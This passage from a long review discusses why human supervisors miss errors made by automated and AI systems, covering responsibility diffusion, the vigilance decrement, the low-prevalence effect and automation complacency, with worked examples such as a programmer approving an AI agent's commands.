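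Other experiments complicate both findings. Le and colleagues describe earlier work in which a robot lowered people's sense of control about as much as a human partner did, but a mechanical pump did not. In *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, a doctoral thesis, people's agency ratings fell whether they thought their partner was a human, a robotic avatar or a preprogrammed computer. So it is unclear whether a machine has to seem like an agent to have this effect. Indirect measures don't always rise either. In *Modulations of one's sense of agency during human–machine interactions*, an experiment with 28 people, the sense of agency, measured through time estimates, fell sharply when the partner was a servomotor.

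In the first experiment, participants also stopped the circle themselves less often with Bobby (68% of rounds) than alone (82%). This drop is consistent with diffusion of responsibility but doesn't demonstrate it, because Bobby may simply have acted before they would have. If that had happened in all of the 30% of rounds in which he stopped the circle, and participants had otherwise behaved exactly as they did alone, they would have stopped it in about 58% of rounds, below the 68% observed.

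### Who gets the blame in a human–AI team

The bank-lending study mentioned earlier is one of four in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, for which Nyilasy and colleagues recruited 1,801 people. In all four, participants held a person more responsible for a team's mistake when the person's teammate was an AI than when it was another human. Participants read about a two-member team that had made a mistake in processing bank loans, with no indication of which member had caused it. The second member was either an AI or another employee. Participants rated the first member's responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, with some imagining that they were this person and others judging a stranger.

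| Study and scenario | Whose responsibility | With a human teammate | With an AI teammate | Difference |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1: discrimination | Their own | 40.8 | 47.8 | 7.0 |
| 2: falsified finances | Another employee's | 51.4 | 64.6 | 13.2 |
| 2: filing error | Another employee's | 53.8 | 65.0 | 11.1 |
| 3: unaffordable loans | Their own | 48.5 | 58.9 | 10.4 |
| 4: discrimination | Their own | 45.3 | 55.6 | 10.3 |
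| 4: discrimination | Another employee's | 55.1 | 64.1 | 9.0 |

(The paper's summary table puts the largest difference at 14.2, but the averages in the text and the regression both fit 13.2.)

Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see an AI as bound by its instructions, and so see the human as the one who could have decided otherwise. In the second study, people rated the human as having more autonomy when the teammate was an AI, and these ratings statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect on responsibility. This evidence is suggestive at best, because participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility and may have adjusted one answer to justify the other. Neither ratings of the teammate's mental abilities nor feeling threatened by AI explained the effect.

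All four studies compared AI partners with human ones, and none had a condition in which somebody worked alone. Diffusion is measured against acting alone, so the studies do not show that it is absent with machines. A person could feel much less responsible with an AI than alone and still feel more responsible than with a colleague.

Another limitation is that the sliders in the last three studies divided responsibility between the two teammates, so rating one as more responsible meant rating the other as less responsible. Someone who held both fully responsible would have put the slider in the middle, as would someone who blamed neither. The sliders can therefore show how people split responsibility but not whether they assign less of it in total, which is the main worry about diffusion.

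### One button for the drone

In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 participants supervised a simulated autonomous delivery drone in ten videos. In each video, a critical situation arose, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and an alarm handed control to the participant. Ten seconds later, six possible actions appeared, and the participant had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. An AI greyed out the actions it considered unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. A correct action was always available in the first nine videos. In the last, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one crash before they answered questions about responsibility.

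People with a single available action felt less responsible for the crash than the other groups did. They also felt that they had contributed less to it and had known less about the situation. Having two actions made people feel about as responsible as having six. (The abstract says that the groups did not differ in how responsible they held the AI, but the results section reports a significant difference between those with one action and those with six.)

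The people who felt least responsible made the best decisions. This was almost inevitable, because their only option in the first nine videos was the right one. The result still shows that a design can improve people's decisions while weakening their sense of responsibility. It does not show that a weak sense of responsibility is harmless. To test that, Faas and colleagues would have needed a case where the only option was wrong and a careful person could have prevented the crash by rejecting it.

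Whether this was diffusion is also doubtful. Diffusion implies that a person who could have acted feels less obliged to because others could have acted too. Philosophers commonly hold that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they helped to cause it and understood enough about what they were doing. A participant with one button and no way to save the drone met neither condition well, so her low rating may have been accurate.

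A user who can only accept or reject an AI agent's next step is in a similar position to the participants with one button, but rejection is more useful to her because it can often prevent harm. Participants could not rescue the drone by rejecting an action, and they seldom tried. Those with one available action rejected it in about 3% of decisions, and the other groups rejected every action in less than 2%. Two options were enough to keep people feeling responsible for the drone, so a real choice between yes and no might also keep the user feeling responsible. But if rejecting an action only makes the agent stop work or ask again, she may come to see approval as the only practical answer.

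### Telling doctors who is responsible

*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) reports a randomised trial with doctors in China. Unlike the studies discussed so far, it changed who was officially responsible and then measured how well people worked. Each doctor diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from the language model GPT-5.2, and could revise any diagnosis that differed from the model's. Before they began, one group read that they bore full responsibility for the diagnosis, and another read that it was shared equally. A third group saw reminders of responsibility when they disagreed with the AI, which Liu and Wu called "dynamic responsibility". A control group received no such instructions. The analysis covered 96 doctors, 24 in each group.

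| Responsibility | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Control | 59% | 0.15 |
| Full | 60% | 0.19 |
| Equal | 50% | 0.38 |
| Dynamic | 72% | 0.04 |

Doctors who shared responsibility equally with the AI were significantly worse than the control group at judging how likely they were to be right. They also made fewer correct diagnoses, but this difference could be due to chance (p = .07). Telling doctors they were fully responsible made no detectable difference, perhaps because they normally assume this anyway. Even so, the result suggests that declaring a supervisor fully accountable may not improve oversight.

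The groups started out about equally accurate, so the differences arose after the doctors saw the AI's advice. The equal and dynamic groups both agreed with the AI more often and changed more of their diagnoses than the control group did. The dynamic group seems to have been better at choosing which diagnoses to change.

Liu and Wu mention both social loafing and diffusion of responsibility as possible reasons for the equal group's results, but acknowledge that they measured neither effort nor felt responsibility. The doctors may have worked less hard, felt less responsible, or taken the phrase "equal responsibility" as a hint that the AI was as competent as they were. The dynamic group's success is just as hard to interpret, because a prompt at the moment of disagreement is a cue to think again and might have worked equally well without mentioning responsibility. A fifth group, given a neutral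 reminder such as "Please check this case once more", would have helped to test this. Liu and Wu also suspect that doctors could get used to the prompts and start to ignore them.

### From imagined mistakes to real supervision

The bank studies asked people about a mistake everyone already knew about. Nobody in the scenarios had to search for a problem, interrupt a process or risk a false alarm. A supervisor has to decide whether to look closely without knowing whether anything is wrong, and usually nothing is. Nyilasy and colleagues acknowledge that they measured what participants said about responsibility, not what they did.

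There are good reasons to doubt that what people say they would do in a hypothetical situation predicts what they do in a real one. Lumen Learning notes that people often overestimate how willing they would be to help when the situation is hypothetical. Even people who have just been through a real situation may not know what influenced them. Darley and Latané's participants denied that the other witnesses had affected them, although their behaviour depended on how many there were.

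In simulated supervision, people's ratings of how responsible they felt have also not matched their performance. In the chemical plant experiment, people with a partner checked less than people who worked alone, but did not report feeling significantly less responsible. In the circuit-board experiment, people who worked with a robot found fewer defects, but they did not report feeling significantly less responsible either. In the drone experiment, people felt less responsible but performed better.

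Judgements about blame could still affect oversight indirectly. Darley and Latané thought that witnesses hold back partly because any blame would be shared. The bank studies suggest that a supervisor might expect more blame when her partner is an AI than when it is a colleague, which would give her a reason to be more careful with the AI. But Liu and Wu point out that doctors who fear liability may also make defensive decisions. A defensive supervisor might reject good work or follow the machine because that is easier to justify.

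A direct test would present real errors to people working alone, with a colleague, or with a machine that can step in. Before the errors appear, the researchers would ask each person how responsible they feel. They would then record separately whether the person notices each error and whether they act on it. If responsibility diffuses to machines, people who have noticed an error should act less often or later when the machine could act, and those who feel least responsible should be the slowest to act. None of the experiments described here measured all of this.

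### Crumple zones, gaps and many hands

Three well-known ideas about automation and responsibility concern blame and are easy to mistake for explanations of why supervisors miss errors.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" by analogy with the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for something they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Holding a drone overseer with one available button responsible for the crash would be an example. In the bank studies, people put more responsibility on a human when her teammate was an AI, which fits Elish's argument. The studies can't show that this was unfair, because the scenarios did not reveal who had caused the mistake.

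The makers of a machine that learns cannot fully predict what it will do, and its operators cannot fully control it. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that it may therefore be unjust to hold any of them responsible for the harm it causes, and that it makes no sense to hold the machine responsible either. He called this a responsibility gap. Surveys of whom people blame cannot show whether such gaps exist, because that depends on what people deserve, but they do suggest that people will often find someone to blame anyway.

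When many people contribute to a decision, as officials in a government department do, it can be hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. This older problem, known as the problem of many hands, can arise without a machine. The crash of the Genesis spacecraft, which had more than 100 reviewers, raises it. An AI system involves more people, including those who trained it, sold it, installed it and set its permissions.

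None of these ideas implies that a supervisor was careless. Even if all the Genesis reviewers had felt personally responsible and checked as hard as they could, it would still be difficult to divide the blame among them. An operator in a moral crumple zone may be the most conscientious person involved. Conversely, a supervisor can neglect her work even when the rules make it clear that she will answer for it. To explain why she missed an error, one has to know what she noticed, what she thought the machine would do about it, and whether she felt it was up to her to act.

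## The vigilance decrement and the difficulty of finding rare errors

People also miss errors when they work alone and know that nobody else will check. In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He found that people detect fewer occasional signals the longer they watch, a decline that psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Supervisors of automated systems also look for occasional problems, but many do not watch continuously. Some of their misses may have more to do with how rare errors are than with how long they have been working.

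### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a six-inch pointer that moved round a blank white surface, one step every second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and participants had to report it. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* reports 12 skips in 20 minutes, so about one movement in a hundred was a target.

Detection fell by about a tenth after half an hour, then declined more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on visual monitoring comes from this finding. But Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, point out that the smooth curve is a group average that individuals rarely follow closely.

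People who rested for half an hour after their first half hour recovered completely. Feedback also helped, as Noyes recounts in a short history of the field, and amphetamines helped for a while. In a later experiment described in *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), even 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline.

Klein and Feltmate also report that urging people to be attentive had no effect, but Shalev describes more mixed results. Mackworth told some participants that an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone after an hour, and that they should then be on high alert and expect more signals, but this made no difference. Other participants waited for instructions by telephone, and after an hour they received a single message encouraging them to try harder. Their detection then rose sharply, although waiting for the call had made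 them worse overall. The call interrupted the watch as well as encouraging them, so it is unclear which helped. Either way, a briefing at the start of a shift seems a poor substitute for a break.

### What declines

Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, stress that a falling detection rate alone cannot show whether an observer has become less sensitive to signals or stricter about reporting them. Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about which of these changes occurs. That year, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that only the criterion for reporting a signal changed during a watch, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that sensitivity fell.

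In the same year, Harry Jerison and Ronald Pickett suggested that observers sometimes stop attending to the display. They might look away, doze off or think about something else. Klein and Feltmate explain why this is hard to detect. Someone who isn't attending reports nothing, so she has fewer hits and fewer false alarms, which the usual formulas turn into changes in both d′ and the criterion. Suppose the circuit-board inspector starts with a d′ of 3.0 and a criterion of 0.5, as before. If she daydreams through a fifth of the boards and passes them all, her hit rate drops from 84% to 67% and her false-alarm rate from 2.3% to 1.8%. Her d′ now appears to be 2.5 and her criterion 0.8, although she still judges the boards she looks at in the same way.

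In a 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions, Judi See and colleagues found losses of sensitivity in most of them, averaging 0.71 standard deviations. In the late 1970s, Raja Parasuraman had attributed the conflicting results to differences between tasks, concluding that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. But the largest average loss in the meta-analysis, 0.91, came from seven conditions with slow events and no memory comparison, where Parasuraman's rule predicted none.

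In 2016 David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek argued that many such losses were artefacts. People in vigilance experiments raise so few false alarms that the number can hardly fall. Suppose an observer's d′ stays at 3 while her criterion rises from 1.0 to 1.5. Her hit rate falls from 69% to 50%, and her false-alarm rate from 0.6% to 0.1%. With 75 non-targets in each period, the researcher will probably record no false alarms in either. If he replaces both zeros with 1%, he will calculate that d′ has fallen from 2.8 to 2.3, even though only the criterion has changed.

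To test the argument, Thomson and his co-authors asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals. In one group, the other words included some lures, such as animals without four legs, which people were more likely to report by mistake. Sensitivity seemed to fall when it was calculated from all the words, but not when it was calculated from the targets and lures alone, though the criterion still became stricter. Fraulini and colleagues objected to both the theory and the methods in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al* (2017), and Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson's group overlooked much of the earlier research.

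A newer method does not rely on false alarms. Researchers vary how obvious the target is and plot how often people report it at each level. If people become less sensitive, the curve gets flatter. If they become stricter, they need a more obvious target before they respond, so the curve shifts sideways. If their attention lapses, they miss even the most obvious targets, so the top of the curve drops. In *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021), Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani used this method with 99 people and found all three changes.

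McCarley later changed his mind about whether sensitivity declines. In *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026) had 356 people judge the distance between pairs of dots in visual noise, at a forced pace of 40 pairs a minute. The researchers chose these conditions to encourage a loss of sensitivity, but found decisive evidence against one. Over time, participants became stricter in their judgments and lapsed more often. A reanalysis also suggested that the loss of sensitivity reported in the earlier work came from a badly specified model. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different task in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*.

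Before these two results, Klein and Feltmate thought it was unjustified to rule out losses of sensitivity in every situation. That still seems right, since nobody has repeated most of the older experiments with the newer method. But stricter criteria and lapses now have much better support as general causes. This is fairly good news for supervision, because a person who can still tell a good board from a bad one may respond to a break or a change in incentives.

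### Overload, underload and theories in between

According to overload theories, continuous monitoring is hard work and drains a limited mental resource faster than people can replenish it. According to underload theories, monitoring is so monotonous that people slip into automatic responses or start thinking about something else. Other theories combine elements of both, and they make different predictions about what happens when the task gets harder.

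| Theory | Why people miss more over time | What a harder task should do |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | Effort uses up a mental resource | Make the decline steeper |
| Underload | Monotony lets attention drift | Make it shallower, if the task becomes more absorbing |
| Middle level of demand | Too much and too little demand both impair attention | Help at first, then harm |
| Resource control | Capacity stays the same, but people lose control over where it goes | Make it steeper, because the task can spare less attention |
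| Opportunity cost | Other uses of attention come to seem more worthwhile | Depend on whether the difficulty makes the task more rewarding |

Hemmerich and colleagues find evidence for both of the older theories. Several experiments found steeper declines when the task was more demanding, and lack of sleep made this worse. Others found that people did better when they had a second task alongside an undemanding one, or when the task was more varied. These findings may conflict partly because some changes that make a task harder can also make it more interesting. A fainter crack makes an inspector's job harder but no more interesting, whereas a greater variety of boards may make it both. One experiment found that performance declined under low and high mental load but not under a moderate load, though this result does not always replicate.

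Some evidence for overload comes from tasks that burden memory. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* (2026) reports experiments in which accuracy fell more when people had to use spatial working memory. But slow responses can be mistaken for failing memory. Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, gave 57 students a 40-minute task with or without a memory comparison. The memory version showed a steeper decline only when the researchers counted late answers as errors. The students could still identify the targets, but they took longer.

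In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) tested the idea of a draining resource more directly. They asked 595 students to press a key whenever a zero flashed on the screen and to ignore the letter D and its mirror image. The task lasted nine minutes, with a ten-second pause after each of the five blocks. Half the students saw their accuracy during the pauses, and the others saw only a countdown. Measured sensitivity fell steeply without feedback (d = −1.43) and hardly at all with it (d = −0.19).

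Both groups had the same rest, so rest cannot explain the difference. Robison and colleagues argue that feedback might make people try harder throughout, but could not restore a resource that was running out. They calculated d′ in the usual way from 75 non-targets per block, so their measure of sensitivity may partly reflect criterion shifts or lapses. The overload theory still has a problem, because feedback also slowed the fall in the hit rate. A defender of the theory could reply that people keep a reserve and use it only when a task seems worth the effort. Hemmerich and colleagues describe a proposal of this kind, in which brain cells draw on stored glycogen, but say it needs much more testing.

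The vigilance decrement may have several causes at once. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (Rann and Almor, 2025), 123 people steered in a driving simulation while watching for targets. Different measures of performance began to decline at different times, especially when the targets came quickly, and Rann and Almor concluded that overload, underload and opportunity cost all played a part. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) also argues that no single theory is enough, and highlights recent experiments in which greater motivation and interest reduced both mind wandering and the decline in performance. If motivation can sustain performance this well, fatigue cannot be the whole explanation, at least over short sessions.

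### Evidence from real work

The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that experimenters create the decrement by forcing people to watch something dull that has no consequences. The best evidence on this comes from breast cancer screening. *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed mammogram readings by 360 experts, covering more than a million women. About 1% of the women had cancer, roughly the same share of targets as on Mackworth's clock, but the experts set their own pace and decided when to take breaks.

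The experts detected about the same share of cancers however long they had been working. Over the course of 200 cases, which took most of them more than two hours, the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. They also got faster, from 74 seconds per woman to 55. In part of the data, two experts examined the same batch in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer women as they went on, so the order of the cases cannot explain the change.

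Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think that the experts' criterion became stricter. This did not detectably reduce the number of cancers found in England, perhaps because the experts started out recalling women with very slight signs. In a similar Norwegian study, experts found slightly fewer cancers as they worked through a batch, and their false alarms fell by more. Whether such a shift does harm can therefore depend on how strict people are to begin with.

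Other studies of real work are scarce. Early observations of radar operators found a decline, but a later study of 16 radar operators did not. At an airport, security screeners who worked for up to an hour and took breaks when they chose found as many simulated threats as those who worked for 20 minutes. Hemmerich and colleagues nevertheless reject the idea that the decrement exists only in laboratories, because drivers of automated cars and people on military surveillance also detect less over time. Unlike the mammography experts, these drivers and observers cannot choose when the next event will come.

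### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even at the start of a session (the low-prevalence effect). In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. The images in such experiments usually stay on screen until the person decides. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts this with vigilance experiments, where the signal is so brief that a person can miss it through a moment's inattention.

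Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people adopted a much stricter criterion for reporting one (g = −1.80), but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report more extreme results. People may also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. Studies of baggage screening reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found that people looked at fewer objects in each image.

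A stricter criterion can be sensible. In signal detection theory, the criterion that minimises the total cost of errors is

c = (1 / d′) × ln[ (1 − p) / p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) ]

where p is the share of items that contain a target. Suppose an inspector with a d′ of 3 checks 10,000 boards, 100 of them defective, and treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Her best criterion is about 1.5. She will miss 51 defects and raise 12 false alarms. If she kept the criterion at zero, which would be best if half the boards were defective, she would miss only 7 defects but raise about 660 false alarms. The strict criterion makes sense if a missed defect costs no more than a needless second look. If it could cause a fire, she should accept many more false alarms.

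The low-prevalence effect can also contribute to the vigilance decrement. People who expect more targets than there are will become stricter about reporting one as they learn how rare targets are. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported this explanation for much of the criterion shift. Training people at the true rate for several days can separate the two effects. The low-prevalence effect should then be present from the first minute of the next session, and any further decline in that session would need another cause.

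Feedback affects the vigilance decrement and the low-prevalence effect differently. Summaries after each block helped the students in Robison's study, but Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every decision made the low-prevalence effect larger. When almost every item is a non-target, people mostly learn from such feedback that they were right to report nothing, so they expect even fewer targets.

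### What breaks and inserted tests can correct

Breaks address the effect of time on attention, but they don't make errors any less rare. Some rules require a break every 20 to 30 minutes in airport baggage screening and every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening. However, mammography experts recalled more women after a break without finding a larger share of cancers, so Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting the experts choose the length of their own sessions. That advice does not apply to work where the machine sets the pace.

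An organisation can make errors less rare by inserting ones it already knows about, as airports do with fake threats in X-ray images. Many countries require these fake threats, and a screener who spots one learns immediately that it was a test. Airports use them mainly to train and monitor staff, but Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked whether inserted targets also help people find real ones.

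Their participants looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in one display out of ten. When the researchers mixed 50 extra displays with a T into 250 ordinary ones, people found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. In another experiment, people looked for both Ts and Os. Those whose inserted targets were all the same letter got better at finding only that letter. Eye tracking suggested that people improved because the inserted targets drew their gaze towards similar shapes and they less often overlooked a target completely. A factory that plants cracked capacitors might therefore help its inspectors find cracks but not scratches.

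The tests worked even when people were not told which displays were tests, so the main benefit probably came from making targets seem more common. Feedback still improved accuracy overall. This is consistent with Caruso and colleagues, because people learn from feedback on inserted targets that there was a target to find.

The benefit may come with more false alarms. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, and according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues saw no such increase, but their participants raised so few false alarms that a change in criterion would have been hard to see. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserted tests did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen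 the images.

### A safety driver on a long watch

A safety driver sits in a self-driving car during testing and takes over if it makes a mistake. Her job has most of the features of Mackworth's task. She has to watch for hours, a problem can arise at any moment, and she may have only seconds to notice it, with no way to pause and think. The studies of automated driving that Hemmerich and colleagues cite suggest that she will get worse at detecting critical events, so she needs scheduled breaks even if she feels alert.

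Her target is more complicated than a skipped step, however, because she has to see a cyclist and also realise that the car isn't going to brake. If she sees the cyclist but assumes the car will respond, she has misjudged the car, and her attention may be fine. Researchers could distinguish misjudgement from inattention by staging the same failures early and late in a simulated drive, and recording where she looks and when she reaches for the brake.

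In an experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, people missed more road hazards when hazards were rare, but only if they received feedback. Real driving may provide similar feedback, since drivers see after each uneventful minute that they did not need to act. Inserted tests are harder to arrange on the road than at an airport, because nobody can safely make a car swerve at a cyclist in traffic. Flashing a light on the dashboard would be safe and might show whether a driver is awake, but Becker's results suggest that practice in spotting lights would do little to help the driver spot a cyclist.

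### A programmer who approves actions at her own pace

A programmer may spend all afternoon approving an AI agent's commands one at a time, and harmful commands may be as rare as the skips in Mackworth's clock test, but the two tasks have little else in common.

| | Mackworth's clock | Safety driver | Programmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches continuously | Yes | Yes | No |
| Knows when she has to judge something | No | Usually not | Yes, a prompt appears |
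| Time available to see the problem | About a second | Often seconds | As long as she wants |
| Who sets the pace | The clock | The car and the road | The programmer |
| Problems are rare | Yes | Yes | Usually |

A lapse of attention matters less to her because the command is still there when her attention returns. She can still approve it without reading it, but she would not miss the prompt because her mind wandered. The lack of a deadline should also help, if Gartenberg and colleagues are right that time pressure accounts for some of the decline. It may also matter that her work requires reasoning more than sharp eyesight. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes*, a study of a cognitive monitoring task, people's attention lapsed more often over time, but this only modestly affected their answers.

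The mammography experts are a better comparison for the programmer than Mackworth's volunteers, and they showed no loss of detection. Their example is only partly reassuring, because they were specialists who knew that a mistake could be fatal. But it suggests that if she overlooks a harmful command, the low-prevalence effect is a more likely explanation than the vigilance decrement. After hundreds of harmless commands, she may want strong evidence before she rejects one, or may stop reading each one sooner. A break would not change her belief that commands are nearly always safe, but inserting harmful commands that resemble real ones and cannot run might.

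To show a decrement, researchers would have to insert harmful commands that are equally hard to spot at random points, at the same rate throughout the session, and find that programmers catch a smaller share as time since their last break increases. They would also need to record how often programmers reject harmless commands, and include some blatantly harmful ones to reveal lapses in attention. Faster approvals late in the day would not demonstrate a decrement, since the mammography experts also sped up, and more missed errors could mean that the agent had moved on to harder work.

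They should schedule the breaks at random times, so that they don't mistake the effect of a difficult afternoon for that of a long session. If detection recovers after a break and then falls again, time on task is the likely cause. If it stays low after a break and the next morning, the programmer has more likely learned to expect safe commands or to trust the agent.

Such a study would need about 290 inserted commands early in sessions and another 290 late in them to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70%. If each programmer saw one of each per day, this would take 30 programmers about ten days. Inserting the commands more often would shorten the study, but it would also make harmful commands seem more common, which would weaken the low-prevalence effect present in programmers' normal work.

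## Automation complacency and automation bias

Social loafing and diffusion of responsibility are theories about people in groups, and the vigilance decrement concerns people who monitor without help. None of these neatly describes a pilot alone with an autopilot. In the 1970s, American aviation researchers began to classify some incident reports as "complacency", meaning that a crew had assumed without good reason that all was well. Two decades later, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" for errors that people make because a machine has already offered them an answer. Both terms can apply to someone who works alone or for a short time, as long as a machine does part of the job.

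Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Automation bias means using the system's output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. Suppose the circuit-board inspector passes an unmarked board after a glance. She is complacent if the robot misses enough defects to make a proper search worthwhile. She shows automation bias if she took the missing mark as her evidence that the board was sound. She could be complacent without automation bias if she skipped the search because she wanted to go home, and she could show automation bias without complacency if she searched the whole board but trusted the missing mark over a crack she had seen.

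### Constant and variable reliability

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the best-known experiment on complacency in 1993. Participants in a simple flight simulation kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel. They were also responsible for a set of engine gauges that an automatic system normally handled. When the system failed to deal with a malfunction, the participant had to notice and correct it.

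The system's reliability stayed at either 87.5% or 56.25% for some participants and switched between those two levels every ten minutes for others. The two groups faced about the same number of failures on average, but people with the variable system detected about 82% of them, compared with about 33% for people with the constant system. The changes in reliability apparently led people to monitor the system more closely.

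In a second experiment the gauges were the only task, and participants caught nearly every failure whether or not the automation's reliability varied. This helps separate complacency, which seemed to occur only when people had other tasks as well, from the vigilance decrement, which appears when people have a single dull task. However, the researchers counted missed failures rather than glances, so the experiment cannot show how often anyone looked at the gauges.

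### What an aid does to a person working alone

In the solo flight experiment described earlier, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick compared students who had an imperfect automated aid with students who had none. Those with the aid missed far more of the six unannounced events, although they did better over all 100 events.

The students' net contribution to the overall score was close to zero. The aid was wrong about twelve events, so a student who always followed it would have got 88 right. Students with the aid averaged 88.67. They corrected between five and six of the aid's errors but mishandled about five of the events it got right.

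These students did not think too highly of the aid. It announced 94% of events, and their average guess was 81%. If they relied on it too much, an inflated opinion of its accuracy was not the usual reason. Opinions still mattered somewhat, since students who thought that the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds. (Skitka's summary of this result at one point has it the wrong way round, but the correlations are clear.)

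Competing tasks don't obviously explain this either. If the aid had let students shift their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have steered better, but their steering was not detectably better. They also reported as much effort as students without the aid. Perhaps they were just as busy but left the gauges out of their routine because they expected the aid to alert them when they needed to look.

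### Parasuraman and Manzey's model

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought together the research on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They argued that the two overlap and that attention plays a central role in both.

Their model starts with a person's readiness to rely on a machine, which depends on factors such as her attitude to technology, her confidence in her own skill, and how reliable and consistent the machine is. This readiness does no harm by itself, but when other tasks compete for her attention or she is tired, it biases what she attends to. She may stop looking at the raw readings, or look at them without taking them in, and so lose track of what is happening.

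Usually nothing goes wrong, because the machine is working. When the machine fails, the operator makes an omission or commission error. The model also contains two feedback loops, in which the operator becomes more willing to rely on the machine after each uneventful day and warier after each failure she notices.

The loops explain why complacency can grow in experienced people, who have seen the most uneventful days. They also suggest a remedy, exposing people to an aid's errors during training, which Jennifer Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey had tested in 2008. Their 24 participants supervised a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had met some wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. The researchers measured complacency by recording which readings each participant opened, rather than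 inferring it from errors. Participants who checked least were more likely to follow a false diagnosis, but many who checked too little did not follow one.

A model with so many influences can fit almost any result. Its clearest prediction, which Parasuraman and Manzey drew from their review, is that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for attention. The 1993 experiments support this, but the circuit-board study may not, because its participants had nothing to do except inspect boards. If a better experiment confirmed that those who worked after the robot missed more defects because they relied on it, the model would fit that result only if a person's own thoughts counted as a competing task, and the prediction would then rule out very little.

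### When not checking is the right decision

In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that researchers were calling operators complacent without asking how often they should have checked. An operator watching one instrument can't attend to the others, so the best strategy is to look only rarely at a machine that hardly ever fails. Even an operator who follows this strategy will miss some failures, so a miss does not prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher has to work out the best rate of checking and show that the operator checked less often than that.

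For a single decision the calculation is short. Let p be the chance that the machine has made an error, d the chance that a check would find it, L the loss if nobody does, and c the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c

Suppose an operator supervises 10,000 automatic diagnoses, of which one in 1,000 is wrong. Checking a diagnosis takes her away from other work worth $1, and if the diagnosis is wrong, she has a 90% chance of finding the error.

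| | A missed error costs $500 | A missed error costs $5,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expected benefit of one check | $0.45 | $4.50 |
| Total cost if she never checks | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Total cost if she always checks | $10,500 | $15,000 |

With the cheaper errors, she should not check at all, and it would be unfair to call her complacent for missing all ten. With the expensive errors, she should check everything. But if she thinks the machine errs only once in 10,000 diagnoses, she will calculate a benefit of $0.45 instead of the true $4.50 and stop checking. She is then complacent by the definition used here, even though her only mistake is her estimate of the error rate.

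Continuous monitoring adds the question of how often to look. If a fault persists until the operator sees it, more frequent checks cost more time but let each fault do less damage. With a check every T minutes, a fault runs for T/2 minutes on average before she finds it. Her average cost per minute is

c / T + f × h × T / 2

where f is the number of faults per minute and h the damage a fault does per minute. The cost is lowest when

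T = √(2c / fh)

Suppose an operator loses 1 point for each check and 4 points for each minute a fault goes unnoticed. If faults occur every 200 minutes on average, she should check every ten minutes. Checking every minute would lose her about five times as many points. But a researcher who counted a fault as missed after two minutes would record this ideal operator as missing four faults out of five.

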